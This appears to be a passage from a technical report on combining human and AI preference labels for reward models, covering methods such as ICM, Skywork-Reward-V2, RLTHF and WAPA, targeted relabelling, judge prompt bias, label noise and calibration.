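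The way a developer asks for labels can matter as much as the choice of labeller, so an experiment may find AI labels inferior only because it asked for them poorly. *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025) compared asking Llama 3.1 405B to choose between two responses with asking it to score each one separately. On the same three kinds of data that Lee's team used, scoring raised the model's agreement with people from 73% to 79% for summaries, from 68% to 74% for helpfulness, and from 60% to 82% for harmlessness.

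### Reward models with no human labels

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, went further and removed the human labels used to tune the labeller. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), takes a pretrained model that has had no training on human feedback and looks for a set of labels that makes sense to it as a whole. It scores a set of labels by

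U = α × (sum of the log-probabilities of each label given all the others) − number of contradictions

Here α sets the weight of the model's predictions relative to contradictions. The first term is high when the labels seem to follow one idea that the model has learned. For example, if the other labels mark honesty as less harmful than lying, the model can predict that writing correct code is less harmful than cheating on a test. The second term stops the method from labeling everything "true", since A can't be better than B while B is better than A.

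The search starts with typically eight random labels. It then repeatedly picks an example, gives it the model's most likely label, and fixes any contradictions. It always keeps a new label that raises U, and keeps one that lowers U with a probability that shrinks as the search goes on.

Wen and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 70B on different labels for Alpaca, a set of paired chatbot answers, and compared its choices with the majority vote of four people. The model trained on ICM labels, without any human labels, reached 68.0% accuracy, compared with 65.5% for human labels and 65.2% for GPT-4o's labels. The lead over human labels is slight, about 23 of the 933 test pairs. Each human training label came from a single annotator rather than a majority vote.

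A comparison set of labels with the same accuracy as ICM's but with random errors worked worse. This test put the labels in the model's prompt, which had room for only about 160 Alpaca examples, so random errors had little chance to average out. The result therefore need not contradict the earlier algebra, in which only random errors average out.

The larger test used 5,000 preference pairs and Claude 4 Sonnet. Anthropic's ordinary human labels for the same pairs served as the comparison. The results on RewardBench, a test of reward models, depended on how many human labels there were and how strong the model was:

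- Against only 512 human labels, 5,000 ICM labels did better by 15.2% with the small Claude 3.5 Haiku and by 6% with Claude 4 Sonnet.
- Against 5,000 human labels, ICM did slightly better with Haiku but worse on average with Sonnet.

On two of the hardest parts of the test, nearly every reward model scored close to chance, while Sonnet with 5,000 human labels scored 66%. The human labels seem to have provided information there that the stronger model could not get from its own judgments.

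The team then used each Sonnet reward model to train a chatbot. The two chatbots did equally well on average, but the ICM version did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and coding. A reward model based on Claude 4 Opus scored the responses, so the result doesn't show that people would like the two chatbots equally.

ICM fails when people's preferences can't be predicted from what the model has already learned. The researchers tested it with an invented person who prefers any poem that mentions the sun. The model did no better than chance at choosing between two poems, because nothing about good poetry suggests that rule. A company's policy on medical advice or a particular community's sense of humour could present the same problem. Human labels are most useful for preferences like these, while the model may already be able to judge general helpfulness fairly well.

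Moral judgments seem to be partly in the second group. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026), ICM labelled 4,000 examples, and a reward model trained on them labelled the rest. The final reward model was right on 71.3% to 75.4% of moral judgments, close to the result with human labels.

### A few human labels among millions

Most developers can mix human and AI labels. The *Skywork-Reward-V2* developers collected 40 million preference pairs from public sources and trained their main reward models on 26 million of them. People took part only in the first stage of about a million pairs, so the human share was at most about 4%.

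The human labels had much more influence than their share of the data, because one human label could affect thousands of others. In each of eight rounds, the developers tested the current reward model on human-labelled pairs and looked for unlabelled pairs similar to the ones it got wrong. Several language models then labelled those pairs, with similar human-labelled pairs in their prompts as examples. In the second stage, a reward model trained only on human-verified pairs helped decide which of the remaining millions of pairs to keep.

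To see how much this guidance mattered, the developers ran the eight rounds again with language models and a reward model doing the filtering, but no human-labelled examples. The scores are averages over benchmarks:

| Training data | Start | After 4 rounds | After 8 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 70.0 | 71.0 | 72.2 |
| AI filtering | 71.0 | 72.2 | 74.2 |
| AI filtering, rejected labels reversed and added | 70.5 | 72.0 | 74.5 |
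| Human-guided filtering | 71.0 | 75.0 | 79.0 |
| Human-guided filtering, rejected labels reversed and added | 73.0 | 79.0 | 83.0 |

If a filter rejects mostly wrong labels, reversing them produces good training data. Reversing the rejected labels added 4 points with human guidance and almost nothing without it, so without guidance the AI filter was probably rejecting many correct labels. When people checked a sample of reversed labels from the second stage, they agreed with 92% of them. They agreed with 60% when two older reward models did the filtering.

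The AI-only version used the pairs and the reward models from the human-guided rounds, so a pipeline with no human labels at any stage might have done worse.

In an early version of the project, adding 12 million unfiltered pairs did not improve on the starting reward model. With filtered data, about 290,000 pairs were enough to train a model that beat the best earlier open reward model, which was almost nine times larger.

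The developers also tested each part of a single round. Filtering new pairs with language models alone raised the score by 0.1 points, while human filtering raised it by 2.3. Adding similar human-labelled examples to the labellers' prompts raised the score by another 0.9 points.

But the gain from human labels depended heavily on how people made them:

| What annotators had | Gain over the starting reward model |
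|---|---|
| The conversation and two responses | 0.4 |
| Also a description of the task and guidelines for judging it | 1.1 |
| Also search engines, language models and rules for using them | 3.2 |

The first gain is too small to trust because each group of annotations used a different set of pairs, and reward models trained on those sets before the test already differed by up to 0.6 points. The rest of the pipeline also stayed in place, so even the 0.4 may not all come from human judgment.

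Quick human judgments were therefore not much better than AI filtering. The big gain came when annotators could look up facts, have a language model run code, and follow guidelines that a language model had drafted. These still count as human labels, but the 3.2 points reflect the work of people using AI. The same increase in the human share could therefore show a large benefit with careful labels and none with quick ones.

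When the developers relabelled their verified pairs, the gaps between the methods depended on whether the pairs were objective or subjective:

| Labelling method | Agreement, objective pairs | Agreement, subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Language models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without language models | 81% | 76% |
| Language models and people | 87% | 77% |
| The same, with similar verified examples | 93% | 84% |

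Adding language models to human judgment improved results by 6 points on objective pairs and by 1 point on subjective ones. Language models alone were furthest behind people on subjective pairs, which suggests that a limited supply of human labels would be more useful there. However, the verified labels came from people using language models, so the comparison favours methods that combine the two.

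The labellers in these tests were models from 2024 and 2025. The developers couldn't afford to use the strongest reasoning models of the time throughout, and they leave open whether better models could do the filtering alone. The 0.1-point gain was measured with those labellers, and today's models would probably do better.

### The range between none and all

None of these experiments varies the human share from 0% to 100% while keeping the pairs, the number of labels and the quality of the labels fixed. Lee's team tested all-AI and all-human labels, but their combined version changed the number of labels. The Skywork tests changed the filtering and the quality of the human work. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* comes closest, with trusted shares of 5% to 30%, but it used an AI model in place of human labelers.

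A reported percentage can also refer to written critiques rather than labels. The training set for *EnGRICH* (2026), a reward model that learns from such critiques, has 60,000 pairs. All of them have preference labels, and 12,000 (20%) also have critiques derived from human ones.

Testing mixtures matters because they may not all perform equally well, even if human labels alone and AI labels alone produce equally good reward models. Suppose annotators often miss bugs in code, so they choose the better program only 45% of the time, while the AI labeller chooses it 80% of the time. On padded answers, the rates are reversed. A reward model trained on only one kind of label ranks responses incorrectly in one of the two groups. With equal shares, the better response wins 62.5% of the labels in both groups, so the reward model ranks both correctly. Any human share between about 15% and 85% would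 have the same effect. If both labellers made the same mistakes, no mixture would help.

Finding out which case applies would take a lot of human evaluation. On summaries, the results with no human labels and with only human labels differed by 2 points (71% and 73%). Detecting a difference that small with 80% probability takes about 8,000 independent comparisons for each policy, or 40,000 for a test of five shares.

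## Experiments that change where the human labels go

Placement experiments keep the number of human labels fixed and change which pairs receive them. In the earlier arithmetic, human labels placed on the biased pairs had the same effect as ten times as many placed at random, but that assumed somebody could find the biased pairs. To find them in practice, a developer needs some signal that an AI label is wrong.

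### Relabelling the pairs a reward model doubts

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, get that signal from a reward model trained on the AI labels. The name stands for reinforcement learning from targeted human feedback, and the method works in rounds:

1. An AI labeller, GPT-4o in the main experiments, labels every pair.
2. The researchers train a reward model on those labels.
3. For each training pair, they subtract the score of the response the AI rejected from the score of the one it chose, and they sort the pairs by this gap.
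4. People relabel pairs near the bottom of the list.
5. The next reward model trains on the human labels, each repeated four times, and on the AI labels with large gaps. Doubtful pairs that nobody checked stay out.

Suppose the AI labeller chose response A over response B. If the reward model scores A 3 points higher than B, the label fits what the model learned from other pairs. If the gap is 0.1, the model scores the two responses almost equally. If A scores 3 points lower, the label contradicts the other pairs so strongly that the method reverses it without human review. Human annotators start with the pairs just above the range where labels are reversed, then move on to pairs where A's score minus B's is higher.

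The researchers ran the rounds on a random quarter of each dataset, and people relabelled 4% of its pairs in each round. The last reward model then labelled the whole dataset. A budget of 6% of the dataset covers 24% of the quarter. GPT-4o got about 25% of labels wrong on one of the datasets, so if every human label corrected an error, that quarter would have almost no errors left. Using an eighth of the data limited the accuracy, probably because it left too little variety.

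On HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public collection of helpful and harmless dialogues, accuracy on held-out pairs rose from 74.7% with GPT-4o's labels to 89.6% with 6% targeted human labels. On TL;DR, a collection of Reddit summaries, it rose from 78.8% to 88.0% with 7%. Targeted labels improved accuracy 15.9 times as much as the same number of randomly placed human labels on HH-RLHF, and 5.3 times as much on TL;DR, which implies that random placement added only about one or two points.

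The researchers also trained policies with DPO and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet compare their responses with the starting model's:

| Win rate, % | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o labels only | 49.2 | 59.2 |
| With random human labels | 52.5 | 59.8 |
| RLTHF | 58.1 | 62.3 |
| All human labels | 55.7 | 60.2 |

RLTHF did better than using only human labels, which Xu and colleagues attribute to the filter that keeps noisy pairs out of training. The lead is small but probably not due to chance, since with 4,000 test prompts each figure has a margin of error of about 1.5 points.

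Random placement lost to a whole package, though. The random version had no repeated labels, no filter and no concentration on a quarter of the data. An ablation, which removes parts of a method to see what each contributes, comes closer to isolating placement. It used the weaker GPT-4o mini as the labeller and ran for five rounds:

| Accuracy after five rounds, % | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
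| Before any rounds | 75.0 | 74.7 |
| No human labels | 75.7 | 75.2 |
| Targeted human labels, without repetition or filtering | 75.8 | 76.0 |
| Full method | 87.7 | 83.7 |

Targeted labels alone barely improved the reward model, even though people had relabelled about a fifth of the pairs in the quarter. Most of those labels probably didn't correct an error, since otherwise few errors would have remained and the reward model should have improved a lot. This is probably because a reward model trained on wrong labels partly learns to fit them, so it no longer flags them. Leaving doubtful pairs out of training lets the next model score them without having seen their labels.

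Repetition seems to matter less than the filter. With the filter in place, using each human label only once slowed progress in the early rounds but helped in later ones, when there were enough human labels to have an effect without repetition. Eight copies of each label was too many. Spreading the labels over several rounds also worked better than collecting them all at once, by up to 4.2 points.

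### Where RLTHF's human labels came from

These accuracies are much higher than reward models usually reach on this kind of data. Lee and colleagues trained reward models entirely on human labels, and these reached 72% to 76% on helpful and harmless dialogue. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (Galatolo and Beloucif, 2026) puts agreement between HH-RLHF's annotators at about 63%.

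An appendix to *RLTHF* explains the difference. Xu and colleagues trained a reward model on all the original human labels, then reversed every label that didn't match the model's prediction (25% of labels in HH-RLHF and 20% in TL;DR). Every label in the resulting dataset is therefore the model's prediction. All the experiments used these predictions as both the ground truth and the "human" labels, and no person labelled anything new.

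The experiments show that one reward model can recover another's preferences from a small fraction of its labels. This is easier than recovering people's preferences, because a reward model applies the same learned features every time. The researchers made the change because the original labels contain many mistakes, which are mixed in with the hard pairs that RLTHF sends to people. In support, they found that DPO on the reversed labels raised the win rate on HH-RLHF from 51.0% to 55.7%, with an AI as judge. But a developer who uses RLTHF with real annotators would send them the pairs on which they are least consistent, then repeat each answer four times. The 6% figure is best read as a result about the algorithm rather than an estimate of how many human labels a project needs.

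### Spending labels on people the AI predicts badly

An AI labeller can be accurate on average and still mispredict some people's preferences. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) studies a labeller that uses a person's profile to predict which response they would prefer. Its method, Welfare-Aware Preference Acquisition (WAPA), collects human labels for the people whose preferences the AI predicts worst, and for any group the developer chooses to favour.

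The labeller is Qwen3-4B, a small model. It gives the first response a probability p of being preferred. Three much stronger models make the same prediction, and their average, μ, stands in for the truth. The expected squared error of the AI label is then

s = μ(1 − p)² + (1 − μ)p²

For a pair with p = 0.5, s is 0.25 whatever the stronger models predict. For a pair with p = 0.9 and μ = 0.2, s is 0.65. WAPA would send the second pair to a person, whereas a rule based on the labeller's uncertainty would send the first. WAPA then multiplies s by the priority of the person's group and by a factor that grows when the existing labels represent that person badly. In one of the two main settings, a person whose labels score 0.75 for accuracy counts about 1.6 times as much as one whose labels score 0.85.

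Ding and colleagues tested several selection rules on the same pairs with the same budget, so their results also compare the signals directly. The table gives the accuracy of the final labels for one of the four main collections, with human labels on 20% of pairs and equal priority for everyone. A score of 100 means no squared error.

| How the pairs were chosen | Average person | Worst-represented tenth |
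|---|---|---|
| No human labels | 81.9 | 77.1 |
| At random | 85.5 | 81.8 |
| Labeller's uncertainty | 86.8 | 81.8 |
| Disagreement among the three stronger models | 87.4 | 83.6 |
| WAPA | 90.4 | 87.5 |
| Best possible choice | 96.8 | 94.6 |

For the worst-represented people, the labeller's uncertainty predicted its errors no better than chance. A labeller that misinterprets someone's profile can give wrong answers with high confidence, so uncertainty can miss them. Disagreement among the three stronger models did somewhat better, but it also misses pairs where all three confidently give the opposite answer to the labeller's. WAPA finds those pairs because it compares the labeller's output with the average of the three models' outputs.

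The researchers then trained policies with DPO. Replacing all the AI labels with true ones improved the policy's predictions of people's preferences, and WAPA recovered 75% to 86% of that improvement with true labels on 20% of pairs. Choosing pairs by uncertainty recovered 40% to 49%. But the whole improvement was small. WAPA led BAL-PM, an established selection method, by only 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points, which was about a quarter of the whole improvement.

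Choosing which people to favour affected the trained policy less than finding the bad labels did. In the two collections where Ding and colleagues varied the priorities, the scores of people seen in training changed by at most 0.13 points. WAPA outscored random and uncertainty-based selection by at least 0.37 points.

The preferences in the training experiments were synthetic, with choices generated for written profiles rather than made by real people. Strong language models probably predict these choices better than real people's choices, which would make μ a better guide here than in practice. In a small human check, 13 raters ranked responses by how well they suited a profile, not by their own preferences. Responses from WAPA's policy had about the same average rank as those from the policy trained on all true labels, but ranked first less often (27% against 38%).

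### Finding errors the AI makes confidently

Uncertainty is the easiest signal to get because an AI labeller can supply it with every label. But choosing pairs by uncertainty misses confident errors and sends human labels to pairs that don't need them. If people split evenly over two responses and the labeller gives each 50%, its label can't be improved, yet an uncertainty rule would send this pair to humans first.

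A labeller's stated confidence can be misleading. Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, asked GPT-5.6 Terra to predict the rolls of 500 weighted dice from written descriptions. When the description had no information about the weighting, the model's average confidence was 91 out of 100. When the description vaguely hinted that the die was weighted, confidence fell to 0.4, although the predictions were about equally wrong. Sending the low-confidence dice to an expert worked no better than picking dice at random.

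Lail's alternative uses human labels already collected to separate the labeller's ignorance from real disagreement among people. On 3,113 sentence pairs, each classified by 100 people, it removed 83% more error than ranking by total uncertainty, with the same number of expert labels. But choosing the items with the fewest human labels worked about as well. In a preference dataset where most pairs have no human label, that simpler rule could not distinguish between the unlabelled pairs, and nobody has tested whether Lail's method could.

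Several AI verdicts on the same pair give a somewhat better signal. In *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026), a grammar correction project, unanimous AI labels matched the human consensus 77.4% of the time, compared with 57.9% for labels from a two-to-one vote. The check covered only 100 pairs. At these rates, if 70% of a dataset's labels were unanimous, they would still contain more than half of the errors. The AI judges also chose full rewrites less often than people did (66.7% vs. 83.3%), and adding votes from judges with the same preference wouldn't reveal that difference.

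Different models can also make the same mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, examined two models that grade answers against written criteria and report a probability for each verdict. They checked whether three language models from other companies repeated each model's most confident errors. The language models repeated 96.0% of one model's errors and 86.5% of the other's, whereas independent errors would have matched about half the time. More expensive language models also repeated them. Requesting a human label only when models disagree would have missed nearly all of these errors.

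This problem may affect preference labels less. Many criteria used a rating scale, and most judges tended to give lower ratings than people did. If a judge lowers its ratings of both responses in a pair by the same amount, its choice between them doesn't change, though a preference for longer responses shared by the judges would change it.

RLTHF looks for wrong labels where the reward model disagrees with its own training labels. Like Pan and colleagues' noise filter, this method finds scattered mistakes but not consistent ones. If the AI labeller always prefers padded summaries, the reward model learns to prefer them too, and the wrong labels rise to the top of the list. Xu and colleagues have people check a sample from the top, but the sample is less than 0.1% of the data and is meant to catch a labeller that has misunderstood the whole task. *Skywork-Reward-V2* avoids this problem by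 measuring the reward model's mistakes against human-verified labels before looking for similar pairs.

Choosing pairs by subject doesn't depend on any model's confidence. For instance, Li and colleagues' AI labeller was no better than chance on multiple-choice questions, so a developer who knew this could send that whole category to people, including pairs the AI labelled with high confidence. The developer first needs human labels or known answers from each subject to learn where the AI fails. The rule is also coarse, since it sends people every easy pair in subjects where the AI does badly and misses the AI's errors in subjects where it does well.

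None of these signals can find an error that every model makes confidently in a subject nobody has checked. Having humans label a random sample of pairs can reveal such errors, though slowly. Random sampling also gives every pair some chance of a human label, which the statistical corrections for biased AI labels require.

### Dividing the work between human and AI raters

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes two ways to combine human and AI labels in rating tasks generally: have both rate everything and merge the results, or decide for each example who should rate it. The second is what this report calls placement. The hope behind both is complementarity, meaning that people and AI make different mistakes and their combined ratings are better than either's alone.

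*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested fact-checking with human labels on only the sentences where an AI was least confident. The AI, which could use a search engine, judged each of 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers 50 times, and its confidence was the share of runs that gave the majority verdict. Across all the sentences, the AI was right 87.7% of the time and the majority vote of human raters was right 80.6% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI only 60.5%. Using the human verdicts for those 280 sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

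More than half of the AI's errors never reached a person. Its accuracy figures imply about 236 errors, of which about 111 were among the 280 uncertain sentences and the other 125 were among the 1,638 sentences it judged alone. The method still worked because the AI's confidence was a fairly good guide to where its errors were in this task. The researchers picked the 62% threshold after seeing which values worked best on the same sentences, so a new set would probably show a slightly smaller gain.

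A larger study, which Jain also led, had less success. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) collected judgments from 416 people on 3,957 questions about topics such as deception, bias and unsafe actions by AI agents. Groups of three people were right 62.5% of the time and Anthropic's Sonnet 65.3%. People were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of the questions, so always choosing the right source would have raised accuracy to 78.0%. The errors of people and models were less correlated (0.41) than those of Sonnet and Gemini (0.60), which is a good reason to get a second opinion from a person rather than another model.

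But the routing rules did not reliably choose the right source. Across 260 combinations of dataset, confidence signal and rater, even the rule that did best on the test questions averaged 0.3 points below the better single source. A router that used the content of the question caught more of the AI's errors than one that used the consistency of the AI's answers, but it also replaced more of the AI's correct answers with wrong human ones. Shi and colleagues suggest testing future methods on questions the AI answers confidently but wrongly, since confidence-based routing may not send those to human review.

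The earlier study had more favourable conditions. Jain's team worked on a single task with a well-calibrated AI, while Shi's team fitted its rules across very different datasets, chosen because models did badly on them. Both studies used questions with a correct answer, which preference comparisons often lack.

Both teams tried showing raters some of the AI's work, which affects how much a human label adds. In the fact-checking study, raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did better when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong. Raters who saw only its search results and quoted evidence did better when the AI was right (79.3% against 71.3%) and no worse when it was wrong. With evidence for the uncertain sentences, combined accuracy reached 91.3%. Practice may explain part of this result, because raters from the earlier rounds could take part again. A later group of more experienced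 raters reached 90.3% without help. The evidence did not help this group, and seeing the AI's verdict and confidence made them less accurate.

Shi's team found a similar loss of independence. On questions that Sonnet got wrong, people were right 36.7% of the time unaided but only 20.6% after seeing three candidate answers from the AI. Labels from people who had seen those answers would count towards the human share but correct far fewer of the AI's mistakes. Developers who want human labels to catch AI errors should hide the AI's verdict, at least until the annotator has chosen.

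### Human labels as examples in the labeller's prompt

A human label can also go into the AI labeller's prompt, where it may influence thousands of other labels. The Skywork developers put up to eight similar human-verified pairs in the prompt. *PrivacyAlign* (2026), a project on what AI agents should keep private, has annotators compare two reference responses to each training prompt, mark what each leaks or omits, and explain their choice. An AI judge reads these notes while scoring new responses to the same prompt during training, so human judgment informs the scores of responses that no person has seen. The notes help only on prompts that people have annotated, so the project also trains a reward model on the notes for use on other prompts.

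Examples can distort the labels as well as improve them. Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026), in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, gave a judge four worked examples and changed how many of them ended in "accept". The judge, Llama 3.1 8B, then decided whether answers to questions about videos were correct. The answers stayed the same throughout, and for each of two datasets the researchers compared the judge with human verdicts on 200 of them:

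| Examples in the prompt | Accepted, NExT-QA | Accepted, MSVD-QA |
|---|---|---|
| 1 accept, 3 reject | 58.0% | 64.0% |
| 2 accept, 2 reject (two sets) | 55.5% and 55.0% | 61.5% and 66.0% |
| 3 accept, 1 reject | 86.0% | 83.0% |
| Human verdicts | 56.5% | 63.5% |

The skew towards acceptance inflated the judge's acceptance rate by 29.5 points on one dataset and 19.5 on the other. A skew of the same size towards rejection had almost no effect. With the skew towards acceptance, the judge wrongly accepted 66 answers on NExT-QA and wrongly rejected only 7.

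Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the judge already leans towards accepting, so examples of acceptance push it further while examples of rejection only cancel the lean. Their figures only weakly support this, because the judge accepted about as often as people did when the examples were balanced. They also tested only one set of examples skewed in each direction, and the set skewed towards acceptance had a different mix of question types. The large rise in acceptance is hard to dismiss, but the lack of a matching drop with examples of rejection needs more tests.

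The researchers did not test judges that choose between two responses. Such a judge can't accept both, so the closest equivalent would be a set of examples in which the first or the longer response usually wins. Reversing the order of half the examples fixes the imbalance in position. Targeted placement could directly cause an imbalance in length. If an AI labeller overrates long responses and people correct its worst errors, the shorter response wins in nearly all the corrected pairs. A prompt filled with those pairs could teach the labeller to prefer short responses even when the longer one is better. Mixing in pairs that the AI got right would reduce that risk.

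A few hundred human labels can instead be used to train a separate labeller. Galatolo and Beloucif fitted a linear classifier to a language model's internal activations using 500 labelled pairs, then used it to label up to 50,000 more. On HH-RLHF, its labels were right 57% to 62% of the time, while the language models they tested as judges, which had 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, did no better than chance. Policies trained on the classifier's labels beat policies trained directly on the 500 human labels, according to an AI judge.

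This approach may suit groups whose preferences differ from those a model learned in training. On PRISM, whose annotators come from many countries, activations for chosen and rejected responses differed in a model that had only been pretrained. Much of that difference disappeared after the model developer's standard fine-tuning. A developer with few labels from such a group might therefore make better use of them by training a classifier on the pretrained model's activations than by asking a fine-tuned chatbot to judge responses.

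## Random label errors and the reward model's confidence

Random label errors mostly change how sure a reward model is, which accuracy doesn't measure. The usual measure of confidence is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, a tester sorts the reward model's predictions into bins by stated probability, compares the average stated probability in each bin with how often people chose that response, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of pairs. Here is an invented reward model tested on 1,000 pairs:

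| Stated probability for the favoured response | Pairs | Average stated | People chose it | Gap, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 200 | 55% | 53% | 2 |
| 60–70% | 200 | 65% | 60% | 5 |
| 70–80% | 200 | 75% | 66% | 9 |
| 80–90% | 200 | 85% | 72% | 13 |
| 90–100% | 200 | 96% | 79% | 17 |

The gaps between the model's confidence and its accuracy average 9.2 points, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.092. The model is overconfident, since its average confidence is about 75% but it is right only 66% of the time.

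Datasets usually store the winner of each pair first, so the first response always wins. If ECE is calculated from the model's probability for that response, only a model that was always certain and always right could get zero. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) therefore tests every pair in both orders, with the opposite label on the second copy. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for measuring reward model uncertainty, does the same. Looking only at the response the model favours, as in the table, gives the same ECE.

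A model can also have a low ECE without being able to tell which response is better. If every pair appears in both orders, a model that always predicts 50% has an ECE of zero. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) describes this weakness and a second measure, the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. Lower Brier scores are better. A model that always predicts 50% scores 0.25, while one that predicts 80% and is right 80% of the time scores 0.16.

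The test labels also affect how well calibrated a model appears. If 70% of people prefer a response, a majority vote records it as the winner, and a model that correctly predicts 70% looks 30 points underconfident. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) instead compares predictions with the share of annotators who preferred each response. Even then, three annotators can't split evenly, so a perfect model would still show some error.

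### Flipping labels on purpose

Shen and colleagues reversed random labels in four public preference datasets and trained reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. They describe performance as unaffected until 30% to 40% of the labels were wrong. That is a bit generous, because with 30% reversed, the models kept only 79% to 95% of their peak accuracy, and guessing already gets 50%. A model with a peak accuracy of 70%, for example, would fall to about 55% if it kept 79% of that peak. The worst result came from a 7-billion-parameter model on HH-RLHF. On UltraFeedback, which has AI labels, every model kept at least 93% of its peak accuracy.

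As more labels were randomly reversed, the reward model's confidence fell steadily and its predicted probabilities clustered around 0.5, but its calibration improved. For a model trained on UltraFeedback and tested on RewardBench, the expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.183 with the original labels to 0.086 with 30% of them reversed.

This is probably because the original model was overconfident on RewardBench. Suppose a model assigns 95% probability to its choices and is right 75% of the time. If flipping 30% of the labels lowers that probability to 68%, the calibration error shrinks from 20 points to 7. A calibrated model that assigned 80% would drop to 62%, an error of 18 points. Random label errors can therefore improve or damage calibration, depending on how confident the model was originally, and the lower ECE doesn't mean that the model learned more about people's preferences.

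In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested a different kind of corruption by replacing some labels in HelpSteer2 with a level drawn at random. People rate the strength of a preference in HelpSteer2 on seven levels from −3 to +3, so a random level points the wrong way three times in seven. The second column below is calculated from that rate.

| Labels replaced | Roughly this share reversed | RewardBench accuracy | RM-Bench accuracy |
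|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.843 | 0.654 |
| 25% | 11% | 0.804 | 0.655 |
| 50% | 21% | 0.757 | 0.629 |
| 75% | 32% | 0.722 | 0.597 |
| 100% | 43% | 0.532 | 0.452 |

Replacing 25% of labels is therefore much milder than flipping 25%. The row with 75% of labels replaced is the closest match to Shen and colleagues' 30% flips. In that row, the model kept 86% of its clean RewardBench accuracy, which is within the range they found.

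Afsharrad and colleagues also tested "systematic shift noise", which moves each affected label one level up or down with equal probability, so a +2 becomes +3 or +1. RewardBench accuracy was 0.846 even with every label shifted. Despite the name, the shifts have no consistent direction, so they largely cancel. A single shift can turn a slight preference into a tie but can't reverse it. The test didn't cover directional bias, such as an AI labeller consistently favouring longer responses.

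Some of the differences are probably due to chance, because each condition had one training run and accuracy was lower with 75% of labels shifted (0.808) than with all of them shifted. The drop from 0.843 to 0.804 is about the same size as that difference, and RM-Bench shows no drop at that level.

The reward model stays accurate because random flips below 50% don't change the expected ranking of the responses, and because public datasets often have more labels than the model needs. By the earlier formula, flipping 30% of the labels leaves about as much information as clean labels on a sixth of the pairs. Shen and colleagues found that 10% to 25% of HH-RLHF, depending on the model, was enough to reach 95% of the accuracy from the whole dataset, while SafeRLHF required at least half of its data.

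### When lost confidence matters

Reinforcement learning depends on the size of the reward gap between two responses, while picking the better response depends only on which reward is higher. If all the gaps shrink by about the same factor, lowering the KL penalty makes up for it. This doesn't work when some subjects have noisier labels than others. Suppose people prefer the better response 80% of the time in two subjects, and 10% of labels are flipped in one and 30% in the other. The learned gaps are 1.05 and 0.49, so training pushes the policy toward the better response more than twice as hard in the first subject, even though the human preference is equally strong in both.

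With random label errors, a fixed confidence threshold for sending pairs to a human can fail completely. If a reward model fits labels with 30% random flips, its confidence never exceeds 70%, so a rule that sends a human every pair at or below 70% sends all of them. Sending the least confident tenth is safer because it depends only on how the pairs rank by confidence.

That order can be wrong too. Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, tested 50 AI judges on the adversarial part of LLMBar, where the answer that looks better is the worse one. The margin behind a judge's verdict predicted whether the verdict was correct worse than chance. A small classifier, trained on the judges' internal activations and human labels, predicted correctness much better. LLMBar is an extreme case, and the classifier's advantage disappeared on benchmarks where length didn't predict the human label.

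Developers also measure uncertainty with an ensemble, a group of reward models trained separately on the same data. *RewardUQ* gives each response an interval around the group's average score and counts a prediction as confident if the intervals for the two responses don't overlap. Suppose each interval extends 0.4 either side of the average. Clean labels on an 80% preference give a score gap of 1.39, so the prediction counts as confident. Flipping 30% of the labels shrinks the gap to 0.49, and the intervals overlap even though the order is still right. A method that penalises uncertain rewards would then weaken a correct signal.

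The spread between the models mainly reflects how little data they had, so it doesn't reveal a bias in the labels they share.

### Confident labels on questions that divide people

A label can also have the opposite fault and imply more certainty than people have. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined the individual judgments behind two human-labelled datasets and found that annotators' preferences diverged on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. In samples of these diverging pairs, the researchers attributed most of the disagreements to taste or an unclear request. Response length played a part in 38% of the sampled pairs from MultiPref and 44% of those from HelpSteer2. One prompt asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and the two responses were 356 and 53 words long.

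Taking a majority vote erases disagreement among annotators. A 3–1 split gets the same label as a unanimous vote, so the training target rises from 75% to 100%. On HelpSteer2, a model trained to predict combined scores from 1 to 5 scored the two responses in a pair 1.57 points apart on average when annotators agreed, and still 1.34 points apart when they had strong preferences in opposite directions.

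On MultiPref, keeping every annotator's label made a Bradley-Terry model less confident on pairs that divided annotators, but also on pairs where they agreed. The probability it gave the chosen response on agreed pairs fell from 0.79 to 0.67, and the model still couldn't clearly distinguish the two kinds of pairs. Zhang and colleagues did better with a model that predicts a distribution of scores for each response, which raised the chance of correctly telling a divided pair from an agreed one by 16 percentage points.

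AI labels can be far too confident on pairs where people disagree. Zhang and colleagues found that AI judges consistently picked a winner even on these pairs. For the persuasive arguments in *STATe-of-Thoughts*, an average of 65.2% of annotators sided with the majority, and the AI judge matched the majority 72.0% of the time. If the AI judge was equally likely to match large and small majorities, about 57% of people would agree with a typical AI label, but a hard label trains the reward model towards 100% confidence. The 60% limit that Bai and colleagues put on their AI labels would be about right here.

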